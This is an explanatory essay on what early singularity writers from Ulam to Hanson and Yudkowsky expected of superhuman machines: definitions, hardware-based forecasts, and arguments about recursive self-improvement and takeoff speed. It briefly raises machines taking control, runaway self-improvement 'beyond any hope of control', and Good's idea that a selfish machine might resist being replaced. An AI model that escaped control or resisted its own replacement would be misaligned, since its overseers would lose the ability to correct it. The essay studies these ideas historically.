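# What early singularity writers expected artificial general intelligence to do to society

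## What was early singularity writing, and who wrote it?

Early singularity writing is a loose body of papers, essays, talks and novels about what would happen to society once people built machines more intelligent than themselves. Mathematicians, computer scientists, economists and science-fiction writers produced most of it between 1958 and 2008. They disagreed about many things, including how quickly events would move and whether anyone could usefully predict them. Most expected such machines to change human life more than industry had, and perhaps more than farming had.

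People would now call the machine that starts all this an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Few of the early writers used the phrase. They wrote about "human-equivalent" or "human-level" machines instead. Mark Gubrud, a physicist, used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but hardly anyone took it up. Around 2002 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested the same words to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who needed a title for a book of papers. The book appeared in 2007, near the end of the period.

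The early period runs from 1958 to late 2008. It begins with *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary in which Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technology in one sentence that later writers kept returning to. It ends with a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued for several weeks on a blog they shared about whether a single machine could improve itself until it surpassed the rest of the world. Academic philosophers took up the subject soon afterwards. David Chalmers published a long article on it in 2010, which drew 26 commentaries, and he answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply*. From about 2012, deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large bodies of data, gave people working systems to argue about.

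### The writers

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, was the first, or nearly the first, to reach the central idea. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the blogger lukeprog (2012) found that Good wrote of an "explosion" in machine design as early as 1959. The same timeline includes earlier writers who partly anticipated the idea. Von Neumann lectured in 1949 on a threshold of complexity above which automata could build automata more complex than themselves, and Turing in 1951 expected thinking machines to take control at some stage. Good returned to the subject in 1962, 1965 and 1970, and in 1970 he proposed an association to discuss safeguards. His famous text is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Its abstract is mainly about a theory of the brain built on "subassemblies" of neurons, and the lines that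 are often quoted are an aside to that theory.

Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician who helped found the mathematical theory of induction, expressed the feedback between machines and research as an equation in 1985. In books published in 1988 and 1998, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his arguments on the growth of computing power. He regarded robots as humanity's descendants.

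Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science in San Diego, used the word "singularity" in a short magazine column in 1983. Ten years later, he gave the idea its standard statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute.

Hanson, who had worked in physics and AI before economics, wrote from 1994 about uploads, which are working computer copies of particular human brains. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, used "superintelligence" for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he made a case that it would arrive within a few decades. He later introduced the term "singleton" for a world in which one decision-making agency has final control. Yudkowsky,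 still a teenager in 1998, contributed the term "seed AI" for a program that starts below human level but can understand and rewrite itself. From 2001 he also wrote about "Friendly AI", an AI designed with benevolent goals that stay benevolent as it changes itself.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the subject to a mass readership with books in 1999 and 2005. According to Bostrom (2009), the later book extrapolated exponential trends in several technologies to predict a singularity before mid-century. Kurzweil's ideas alarmed Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who in 2000 urged scientists to give up some lines of research.

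| Year | Writer | Text | Main matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Ulam | Obituary of von Neumann | Accelerating technology as a "singularity" |
| 1962 | Good | "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence" | Effects on society |
| 1965 | Good | *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* | The intelligence explosion |
| 1970 | Good | "Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers" | Safeguards and machine motives |
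| 1983 | Vinge | Column in *Omni* | The word "singularity" for superhuman minds |
| 1985 | Solomonoff | "The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence" | An equation for the feedback |
| 1988 | Moravec | *Mind Children* | Robots as successors |
| 1993 | Vinge | *The Coming Technological Singularity* | Routes, speed and dangers |
| 1994 | Hanson | "If Uploads Come First" | An economy of copied minds |
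| 1998 | Bostrom | *How Long Before Superintelligence?* | Hardware and software estimates |
| 1998 | Moravec | *Robot* | Robots and their economy |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | Exponential trends |
| 2000 | Joy | "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" | The case for giving up research |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky | *Creating Friendly AI* | Design of the first machine's goals |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | *The Singularity Is Near* | Exponential trends, continued |
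| 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky | Debate in blog posts | Local or worldwide takeoff |

### From "explosion" to "Singularity"

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the rapid rise in intelligence that would follow an "intelligence explosion". Later writers speak of recursive self-improvement, a process in which a system improves its own ability to make further improvements. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to ...". Vinge quoted this condition, but *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) printed the passage without it, which makes Good's conclusion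 sound more optimistic.

The origin of the word "singularity" is less certain. Ulam wrote that a conversation with von Neumann had turned on the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function behaves so erratically that it has no limit, finite or infinite. Vinge took the term to be von Neumann's own, but Ulam's text does not settle whose it was. Ulam put quotation marks around the previous sentence, in which von Neumann worried that humanity might lose interest in science, but not around this one. Both men were mathematicians, so either could have chosen the term. Ulam (1957) also warned the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, when sending him a first draft of the obituary,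 that it was "written in haste". The safest reading is that von Neumann held some such view and that the phrase may be Ulam's.

The sentence does not mention thinking machines, and Vinge thought von Neumann had still been considering ordinary progress, only a lot of it. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", which he defined as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

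If technology kept improving quickly but nobody ever built a superhuman mind, von Neumann's remark could still be true, but Vinge denied that this would be a Singularity. He expected instead "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", rather like the golden age that the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted, in which progress then stops because human designers can no longer cope with the complexity of their designs.

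Vinge did not insist on AI as the source of the superhuman minds. He listed four routes:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a single superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so close that one could reasonably regard the users as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect itself.

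He took this variety as a reason to be confident that at least one route would succeed. The reason is weaker than it looks because, by his own account, AI, networks and interfaces all depend largely on better hardware, so a stall in hardware would delay all three.

Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for both networks and interfaces, and later writers also apply it to biological enhancement. He suspected it was the easier way, because in humans evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He suggested modest projects: chess tournaments open to human-computer teams, software that helps groups work together, and the internet as a combined human and machine tool.

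It is hard to say exactly what counts as the Singularity. Vinge remarked that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. By that measure, superhuman intelligence had already arrived in 1993, but no Singularity had followed. So the definition must require minds that exceed ours by a wide margin or in a different way. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which involves more than speed. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would ever add up to a human insight. He thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to what the world would look like after the Singularity, though he admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be.

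### The 1998 exchange

By the late 1990s, people often talked about the singularity but seldom examined the idea closely. Hanson tried to fix this in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* by inviting 34 people to comment critically on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each of them. Then, from 6 to 20 September 1998, Vinge, the commentators and anyone else who wanted to join debated it on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

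Hanson's published list of invitations shows that Good, Moravec, Stent, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and the economists Hal Varian and Brad DeLong were invited but did not contribute. The thirteen contributors were the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, the philosophers Bostrom and Max More, the physicist Michael Nielsen, and Hanson, Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg, Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter and Damien Sullivan. Many of them were already sympathetic to large claims about technology, and their criticisms reflected this. Vinge replied that his audiences usually doubted whether anyone could build a human-equivalent machine, whereas these critics mostly objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. The exchange is therefore good evidence of what sympathetic readers found weak in the idea, but it contains much less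 about whether human-level AI was feasible, the point outsiders most wanted to dispute.

Bostrom's comment did the most to clarify the vocabulary. He pointed out that "the singularity" combined at least three separate claims: Verticality (technological progress will become extremely fast, making its curve almost vertical), Superintelligence (minds far beyond the human will exist), and Unpredictability (beyond a certain point nobody can know what will happen). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but it was unclear whether he meant them all as part of the definition. If progress became very fast and superintelligence arrived, but people had forecast the results fairly well, then either there was no singularity or there was one and Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom conceded that this was a purely verbal question, but it mattered because people who had not settled it would talk past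 one another. He thought it a mistake to include Unpredictability in the meaning of the word.

Vinge replied by reducing his position to two claims: that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that this would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". In Bostrom's scheme, this makes superintelligence the core of the definition. Verticality is no longer part of it and is, in Vinge's words, "just a plausible side effect". Unpredictability remains as a matter of degree, though Vinge admitted that his intuition still favoured the strong version. He also denied that anything would become infinite. He had taken "singularity" as a metaphor from general relativity, where he understood it as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. He agreed with McCluskey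 that the suggestion of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness.

Hanson was still not satisfied. On 7 September, Hanson (1998) argued in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* that the radical part of Vinge's view was its timing, because most people would accept that changes on this scale could happen over a billion years, while Vinge was suggesting they might take only a few. Vinge had offered little analysis to support this beyond an analogy with past progress. Writers now distinguish a hard takeoff, in which intelligence goes from human-level to far superhuman in hours to months, from a soft takeoff, which takes years to decades. Vinge expected a fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he considered much safer.

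A few days later Hanson complained, in a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted and disputed, that singularity discussions always broke up because everyone preferred their own concept. On 16 September Hanson forwarded to the list a note in which Vinge (1998) repeated the two points. He then gave up, concluding that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans" (quoted in Lorrey, 1998). That is a little unfair to the 1993 essay, which predicted a runaway "beyond any hope of control", but it is a reasonable description of the two points, which are hard to refute because they specify neither a rate nor a mechanism.

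### Later attempts to sort out the meanings

Yudkowsky divided the field into three schools in a post for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), then called the Singularity Institute. The Alignment Forum's reference page associates each school with a leading figure: Accelerating Change (Kurzweil), the Event Horizon (Vinge) and the Intelligence Explosion (Good). The schools correspond roughly to Bostrom's three claims, but their strong forms conflict, whereas one person can hold all of Bostrom's claims together. The strong version of Accelerating Change holds that technology follows smooth curves, which a forecaster can extend to date future inventions. It is hard to see how someone who believes this could also believe that forecasting fails.

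Sandberg's 2009 survey raised the count to nine meanings, though he credited Bostrom with noticing the main groupings. One of these, the singularity as an inflexion point where accelerating growth begins to slow down, is close to the reverse of the others. Another is progress that becomes infinite in a finite time. Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought this plausible, and he complained that critics dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because they assumed it required a mathematical infinity.

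Academic writers eventually settled on a more exact definition, which *Against the singularity hypothesis* adopts from *The Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection. A singularity hypothesis claims that the growth of a specified quantity will accelerate and that this acceleration will produce a discontinuity in human history. The older definitions fit this only in part. The remark that Ulam recorded includes accelerating growth and a discontinuity, but its quantity, technology in general, is rather vague. Good specifies a quantity, intelligence, and gives a reason for its growth to accelerate. Vinge's two points of 1998 include superhuman intelligence and a break in our understanding, but not the acceleration.

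## When did its authors expect superhuman machines, and on what grounds?

Hanson complained in 1998 that Vinge had put a date on the Singularity with little analysis. But Vinge relied on the standard argument for such dates. The forecaster estimates how many operations per second a human brain performs, projects the falling price of computing forward to when a machine can match that number, and then adds some years for the software.

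In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good guessed that superhuman machines would arrive in 1978, "for what it is worth". He compared the brain with electronic hardware, but only to estimate what the machine would cost. He counted about ten billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites (the branches on which a neuron receives signals), and noted that electronic components would run about a million times faster. His optimism came from evolution, which took billions of years to produce a human baby, though human forms took only a million of those years. He therefore thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, matching a baby, even a baby Newton, would be mostly a matter of expense. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case people would have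 to settle for machines that retrieve information, translate and write uninspired poetry, but he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling.

### From the retina to the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated how much computing power it would take to match the brain. He started with the retina because biologists understand it well and robot-vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 10^9, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 10^14 instructions per second.

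Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because nobody has measured that fraction and another plausible value would have given a different answer.

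Moravec had used smaller numbers before. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled starting in the 1970s with 10^12 operations per second, which he got by counting switching operations in the brain. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 10^14.

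Moravec's dates moved too, mainly because he changed his mind about who would pay. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble the computing power in about ten years. By the end of the decade he hoped for a powerful enough supercomputer in about twenty years, if people tried as hard as the weapons laboratories did. In the 1980s he gave up on special projects and estimated that an ordinary $10,000 computer would be fast enough by about 2020 or 2030. He later raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and cut the price of the machine to $1,000, but the date hardly changed because the cost of computing had been falling faster than before. He insisted on a cheap machine because he saw no reason to tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer imitating one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available".

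### What a factor of 1,000 does to the date

Bostrom took Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as a lower bound. For an upper bound, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10^17. This assumes that the brain has no redundancy, so he thought the true figure could not be much higher and might be much lower.

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. The number of doublings needed to reach the target speed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target speed to that speed. Bostrom considered two doubling times because computer speed had recently been doubling in less than the usual eighteen months.

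| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doublings needed | Date if speed doubles every 12 months | Date if speed doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | about 6 | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10^17 | about 16 | 2015 | 2024 |

A factor of 1,000 is ten doublings, so it moves the date by only ten to fifteen years (Bostrom's rounding makes it eleven to sixteen). The method is attractive because even a large error about the brain changes the date only modestly. But the date depends heavily on the doubling time. Solomonoff assumed in 1985 that the cost of computing halved every four years, and at that rate the same factor of 1,000 takes forty years. The trend also has to continue. Bostrom thought that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, had little predictive value more than about fifteen years ahead, which means after 2012, and both of his upper-bound dates are later than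 that.

In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, passing his lower bound within the window he had predicted, 2004 to 2008. The postscript also described Blue Brain, a new Swiss and American project that made his upper bound look less secure. It was simulating neurons in such detail that simulating a whole brain in real time would need about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, some two hundred times his upper bound. Bostrom did not think a working mind needed that much detail, but nobody could yet say how much it did need.

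Specialists had disagreed even more widely in August 1992, when the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Vinge described it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's computing power. Most agreed with Moravec that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. At Bostrom's doubling times, the smaller gap would take ten to fifteen years to close and the larger one 33 to 50, so even the larger gap would close between about 2025 and 2042. Vinge thought that with a gap this large the Singularity might never come, because hardware would stop improving first.

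### Why fast hardware is not enough

A computer as fast as a brain still needs a program that makes it intelligent. Bostrom reported that Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing speed, but that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

The low hardware estimate also assumes that much of the software problem has been solved. Moravec's figure allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions per second, which he admitted is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. It is enough only for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Bostrom noted that unless engineers can build such programs without first building a whole brain, they will be able to make these savings only after they already have human-level AI. One therefore cannot simply add a separate allowance for software to the early hardware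 date, because the less programmers understand, the more computing power they need.

Builders need computing power to develop the program as well as to run it. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots on supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the machines inside the robots, and then copy the results. Bostrom's dates of 2004 to 2008 are for when the world's best supercomputer could run one brain's worth of computation. Allowing 1,000 times as much power for training would move them to his upper-bound dates.

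Researchers disagreed about how much hardware mattered. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, thought existing computers were powerful enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs (he joked that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins"). Moravec replied that AI researchers had worked for decades on machines that performed about a million instructions per second, because their budgets shrank as fast as computers became cheaper. When the available power grew in the 1990s, programs began to read print, recognise speech and drive long distances. Bostrom used the same history to argue that AI's disappointments in the 1970s and 1980s were no reason to expect it to fail later.

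The history is good evidence that too little computing power holds AI back, but much weaker evidence that enough computing power will lead to the right ideas. Vinge thought developing the software would involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", so he expected self-aware machines to arrive some time after hardware "substantially more powerful" than a brain.

Bostrom estimated that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years, until 2012, to learn the basic principles of the brain well enough to copy them in software, and called this "a wild guess". In support, he pointed to experiments showing that the cortex is flexible. The auditory cortex of newborn ferrets became sensitive to visual features when researchers rerouted its input, and people blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one kind of tissue can learn such different jobs, the brain may use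 only two or three learning rules, and researchers would not have to work out a separate inborn design for each ability.

Bostrom was less hopeful about backpropagation, the usual method for adjusting the connections in an artificial neural network, because it scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Engineers later used it to train far larger networks, and the advances of the deep-learning period owe more to that than to any discovery of the brain's own learning rules. His date fell close to the start of that period, but his reasoning for it was wrong.

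### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff was closer to McCarthy than to Moravec, since he saw theory as the main limit on progress. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) lists one past milestone and six future ones.

| Milestone | What it is | When Solomonoff expected it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer meeting that began modern AI | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving, covering creative work | 1 to 50 years from 1985, more probably 2 to 25 |
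| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps as little as 5 or 10 years after B |
| D | A computer that can read almost any English text and absorb most of it | The same |
| E | Problem solving near human level in the machine's own fields | A few years after C and D |
| F | A capacity near that of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
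| G | A capacity many times that of the community | About 11 years more, from an equation for the feedback |

The estimate for milestone B, 1986 to 2035, is by far the most uncertain, and its fifty-year range carries over to the later milestones. Solomonoff thought too few people were working on general theory, partly because expert systems (programs that apply many stored facts about one field) were making money and drawing bright students away.

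His hardware figures were rougher than Moravec's. He guessed that a machine with the computing power of a brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, then added as an afterthought that this might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10. If the cost halved every four years, an error that size would mean a delay of roughly six to thirteen years. But he suspected that he had also overestimated the size of machine needed for F by at least as much, because the parts of one machine can share ideas much faster than scientists can talk. He therefore assumed that the two errors cancelled out.

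### The forecasts in late 2026

Good published a second forecast three years after guessing that superhuman machines would arrive in 1978, and *The Coming Technological Singularity* reprints it. Good (1970) was vaguer in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, referring only to the next few decades.

| Made in | Writer | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Good | "my guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978" | Failed |
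| 1965 | Good | "more probable than not that, within the twentieth century", someone will build an ultraintelligent machine | Failed |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine "within a few decades" | Failed, on any ordinary reading |
| 1985 | Solomonoff | For a general theory, "anything between 1 and 50 years is possible" | Open until 2035; the likelier range ended in 2010 |
| 1993 | Vinge | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | Open |
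| 1998 | Bostrom | Superhuman AI "within the first third of the next century" | Open until 2033 |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | Human-level machine intelligence in 2029, the Singularity in 2045 | Open |

Some of these dates are less firm than they look. In 2008 Bostrom explained that he had outlined "the case for" his date, which did not rule out a case against, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. Moravec expected the hardware to be cheap enough in the 2020s, but in *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that robot brains would only be starting to rival human intelligence by 2050.

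Solomonoff's order of events has proved less accurate than his dates. Programs that take in huge quantities of English text exist, but researchers still have no agreed general theory of problem solving, so something close to D has come before B. Current models fall short of D because they do not automatically update their underlying knowledge when they encounter something new. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, counts this among the problems still to solve, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He nevertheless expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, though in December 2025 he said it was five to ten years away.

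Other forecasters in 2026 disagree widely. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is at the early end. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually everything will exist before 2028. Such AI would be close to Good's ultraintelligent machine, and its arrival by then would be comfortably within the period Vinge predicted. Their views had changed quickly. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the pace of AI-driven acceleration they now believed they were seeing. They also warned that they had written the update in a hurry.

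The latest of these dates comes from a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. Their median was 2050, according to the blogger Jason Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can anyone score the AGI 2027 forecast?", 2026). The survey's AGI must outperform a top-tenth professional in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Definitions explain little of the gap between this panel and the AI Futures Project. Apart from the cost limit, the AI Futures Project's machine is harder to build, yet its forecasters give it roughly even odds of arriving two decades sooner. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have generally favoured dates between these two.

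Recent forecasting records slightly support the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated AI most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But eighteen months is a short test for a date in 2050, and someone who predicts the next model correctly can still misjudge what remains to be done after it.

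Capability measures disagree as well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, the figure rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares this with records of real work inside AI companies, where models reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. METR's figure is therefore at least fifteen times that of either company.

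Naam concludes that forecasts built on the benchmark are badly misleading. This is a serious objection to extending METR's curve, but it weakens the November forecast less, because that forecast relied mainly on METR's estimate of how quickly Anthropic as a whole was progressing. A laboratory can speed up by giving machines thousands of ten-minute jobs while people direct the work, but Vinge's event requires a machine that can manage without people.

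## Why would machines that design machines set off a runaway?

A machine that could do research without people could also do research on better machines. The early writers concluded from this that machine intelligence would run away from human intelligence. None of them spelled out every step, but their versions share roughly this argument:

1. People can build a machine that designs machines at least as well as human designers do.
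2. That machine can design one more able than itself.
3. Its successor can do the same, and so can the machines that follow.
4. Each gain in ability makes the next gain at least as easy.
5. Nothing outside the design work, such as slow experiments or scarce materials, holds the process up for long.
6. Therefore machine intelligence soon rises far above human intelligence.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, the compounding premise. The earlier steps imply only a series of improving machines. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design a successor that is 10% better. If the successor finds the next 10% in eleven months, and its own successor needs only ten, progress speeds up. But the remaining improvements may be harder to find. If the next two take thirteen and fourteen months instead, progress slows down even though each machine is cleverer than the last. The argument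 therefore works only if the machines' ability rises at least as fast as the difficulty of improving them.

Muehlhauser (2012), the blogger behind the lukeprog timeline, told a critic that an intelligence explosion needs only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans. The argument therefore does not require improvements to compound forever, only until the program reaches that level.

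### From Good's lizard to Yudkowsky's seed AI

In Good's 1962 essay, engineers get from the artificial lizard to the "baby Newton" mainly by spending more money, so most of the progress doesn't depend on machines designing machines. They then educate the machine, show it how it is built and have it work on a successor that is larger and "far more economical". Good expected an "explosive development in science" at this stage, and explained in a note that "explosive" meant far faster than anything before it in any science.

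Good saw two possible obstacles. A selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also wondered whether a brain above a certain size runs into "insuperable problems of organisation", as firms and countries can. That would explain why people are not much more intelligent, and it would weaken the compounding premise. But he preferred other explanations. Neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and a person with a larger head would be top-heavy. Head size would not limit a machine housed in a building, so on this view it could keep growing past the point where evolution had to stop.

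The 1965 version is much shorter. It goes straight from Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which already designs machines better than any person, to an intelligence explosion that would "unquestionably" follow. The definition covers the early steps but does not state the premise that improvements compound. The argument needs that premise because a machine that can design a better one may take a long time to do it or make it only a little better. Machines would produce the later designs, and Good did not try to predict how those designs would work, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

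Another gap in the definition is that it compares the machine with "any man", but people design computers in large teams, and a machine that outdoes the best engineer may not outdo ten thousand engineers. In 1985 Solomonoff treated these as separate stages, and expected a machine near human level several years before one that matches the whole computer science community. Good had part of an answer in 1962. He thought machines could communicate so closely that whether there was one machine or several would be a matter of definition, whereas human committees rely on slow speech.

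Vinge gave a reason to expect acceleration, which Good had mostly taken for granted. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), a version of his NASA essay, he compared three ways of testing an idea. Natural selection tests it in the world, so each trial takes an animal's lifetime. People can imagine the results of an action, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Computers would run such simulations even faster, and their designs would include still more intelligent entities, created on "a still-shorter time scale".

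The comparison is persuasive for problems that people already know how to simulate. An engineer can test a bridge on a computer because somebody has measured the strength of steel. Without such measurements, someone has to do an experiment, and thinking faster does not make a cell culture grow faster. Vinge also knew that his runaway depended on automating the design work. If engineers never managed this, he expected hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s.

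Good's machine designs a successor that somebody has to build, but Yudkowsky's seed AI only has to rewrite its own code. In the posts that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) exchanged on the Extropians list, Yudkowsky described improvements that support further improvements. For example, a program that makes its own code more efficient frees computing power that it can use to look for further efficiency gains.

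A program that improves itself can easily run out of improvements to make. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can compile itself to run faster, but compiling itself again gains nothing. To keep going, a seed AI, one designed to improve itself, would need improvements that make it better at finding further improvements. Yudkowsky was confident that it would find them. He claimed that with as much computing power as a human brain and a project the size of the Manhattan Project, he could build an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. Most of that range would be a hard takeoff, which required fast technologies such as nanotechnology, and he acknowledged that he was relying on an amateur's grasp of them.

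### Faster thought and better thought

A runaway could produce minds that think faster, minds that think better, or both. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for the first kind, a mind like ours that runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would live through about 2,700 years in one day, and Vinge suspected that it would burn out after a few weeks of outside time. An upload running at high speed would be weakly superhuman, and he thought that if no one achieved more than this, the uploads "would not become much greater within themselves".

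Fast components do not guarantee an equally fast machine. In his 1965 paper, Good gave electronics a millionfold advantage in speed over the brain, but he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at once. Some of the speed advantage would go towards making up for having fewer parts than the brain.

Vinge's example of a dog that gains no human insight however fast it thinks also raises a problem for his own argument. The first human-level machines would probably soon become weakly superhuman, because engineers could give them faster hardware. But if extra speed would not give a dog human insight, it may not give a human-level machine greater-than-human insight either.

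The comparison with dogs is unfair to people, though, because people do research and dogs never would, however long they thought. Human research is slow, but people pass on their results, and a thousand years of science has achieved a great deal. Faster human-level minds would therefore speed up whatever part of research consists of thinking. This might lead them to a design for a better kind of mind, but only if human ways of thinking are good enough to find one.

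### The objections of 1998

Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster, and he saw two problems with this. Progress had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, even though human brains ran at the same speed throughout. Computers had since become enormously faster, but progress had not accelerated much.

Hal Finney, a regular contributor to the list, defended Vinge. He replied that many things affect progress, so the first problem did not rule out faster processors making a difference. On the second, he suggested that there might be a threshold, since computers still supplied only a tiny share of all the thinking done by people and machines but would supply most of it within a few decades if current trends continued. Hanson answered that even if total computing power was what mattered, it would double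 about every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

Finney also doubted whether economic growth was the right measure, because laboratories might produce ideas much faster than society could adopt them. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice. This is a good reply, because inventions do not change how people live until they are used. Any claim about society therefore has to include the time it takes to adopt them. Finney's threshold is harder to dismiss. It explains why decades of faster computers had not produced a runaway, but it would explain this equally well if no runaway were ever going to happen.

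Hanson's most damaging objection was to the premise that improvements compound. People usually make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Engineers had used computers for decades to design better computers, which in effect made the engineers smarter, yet Moore's law had not accelerated. Hanson thought their tasks had become harder at the same time.

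Yudkowsky thought this evidence had little bearing on AI, because "constant, unenhanced minds" had been responsible for all the progress so far. He argued that once technology could improve intelligence, the speed of progress would depend on how much progress had already been made, and that such positive feedback tends to push things to extremes. Damien Sullivan, another contributor, denied that the engineers were unenhanced. They used each chip to design the next, and he doubted that they could have made the current chips without the earlier ones. Writing had already given people an external memory and computers had taken over much of the checking, so a machine that also supplied the ideas would be the obvious next step. Sullivan could not see why that step should make progress explosive when the earlier ones had made it only exponential.

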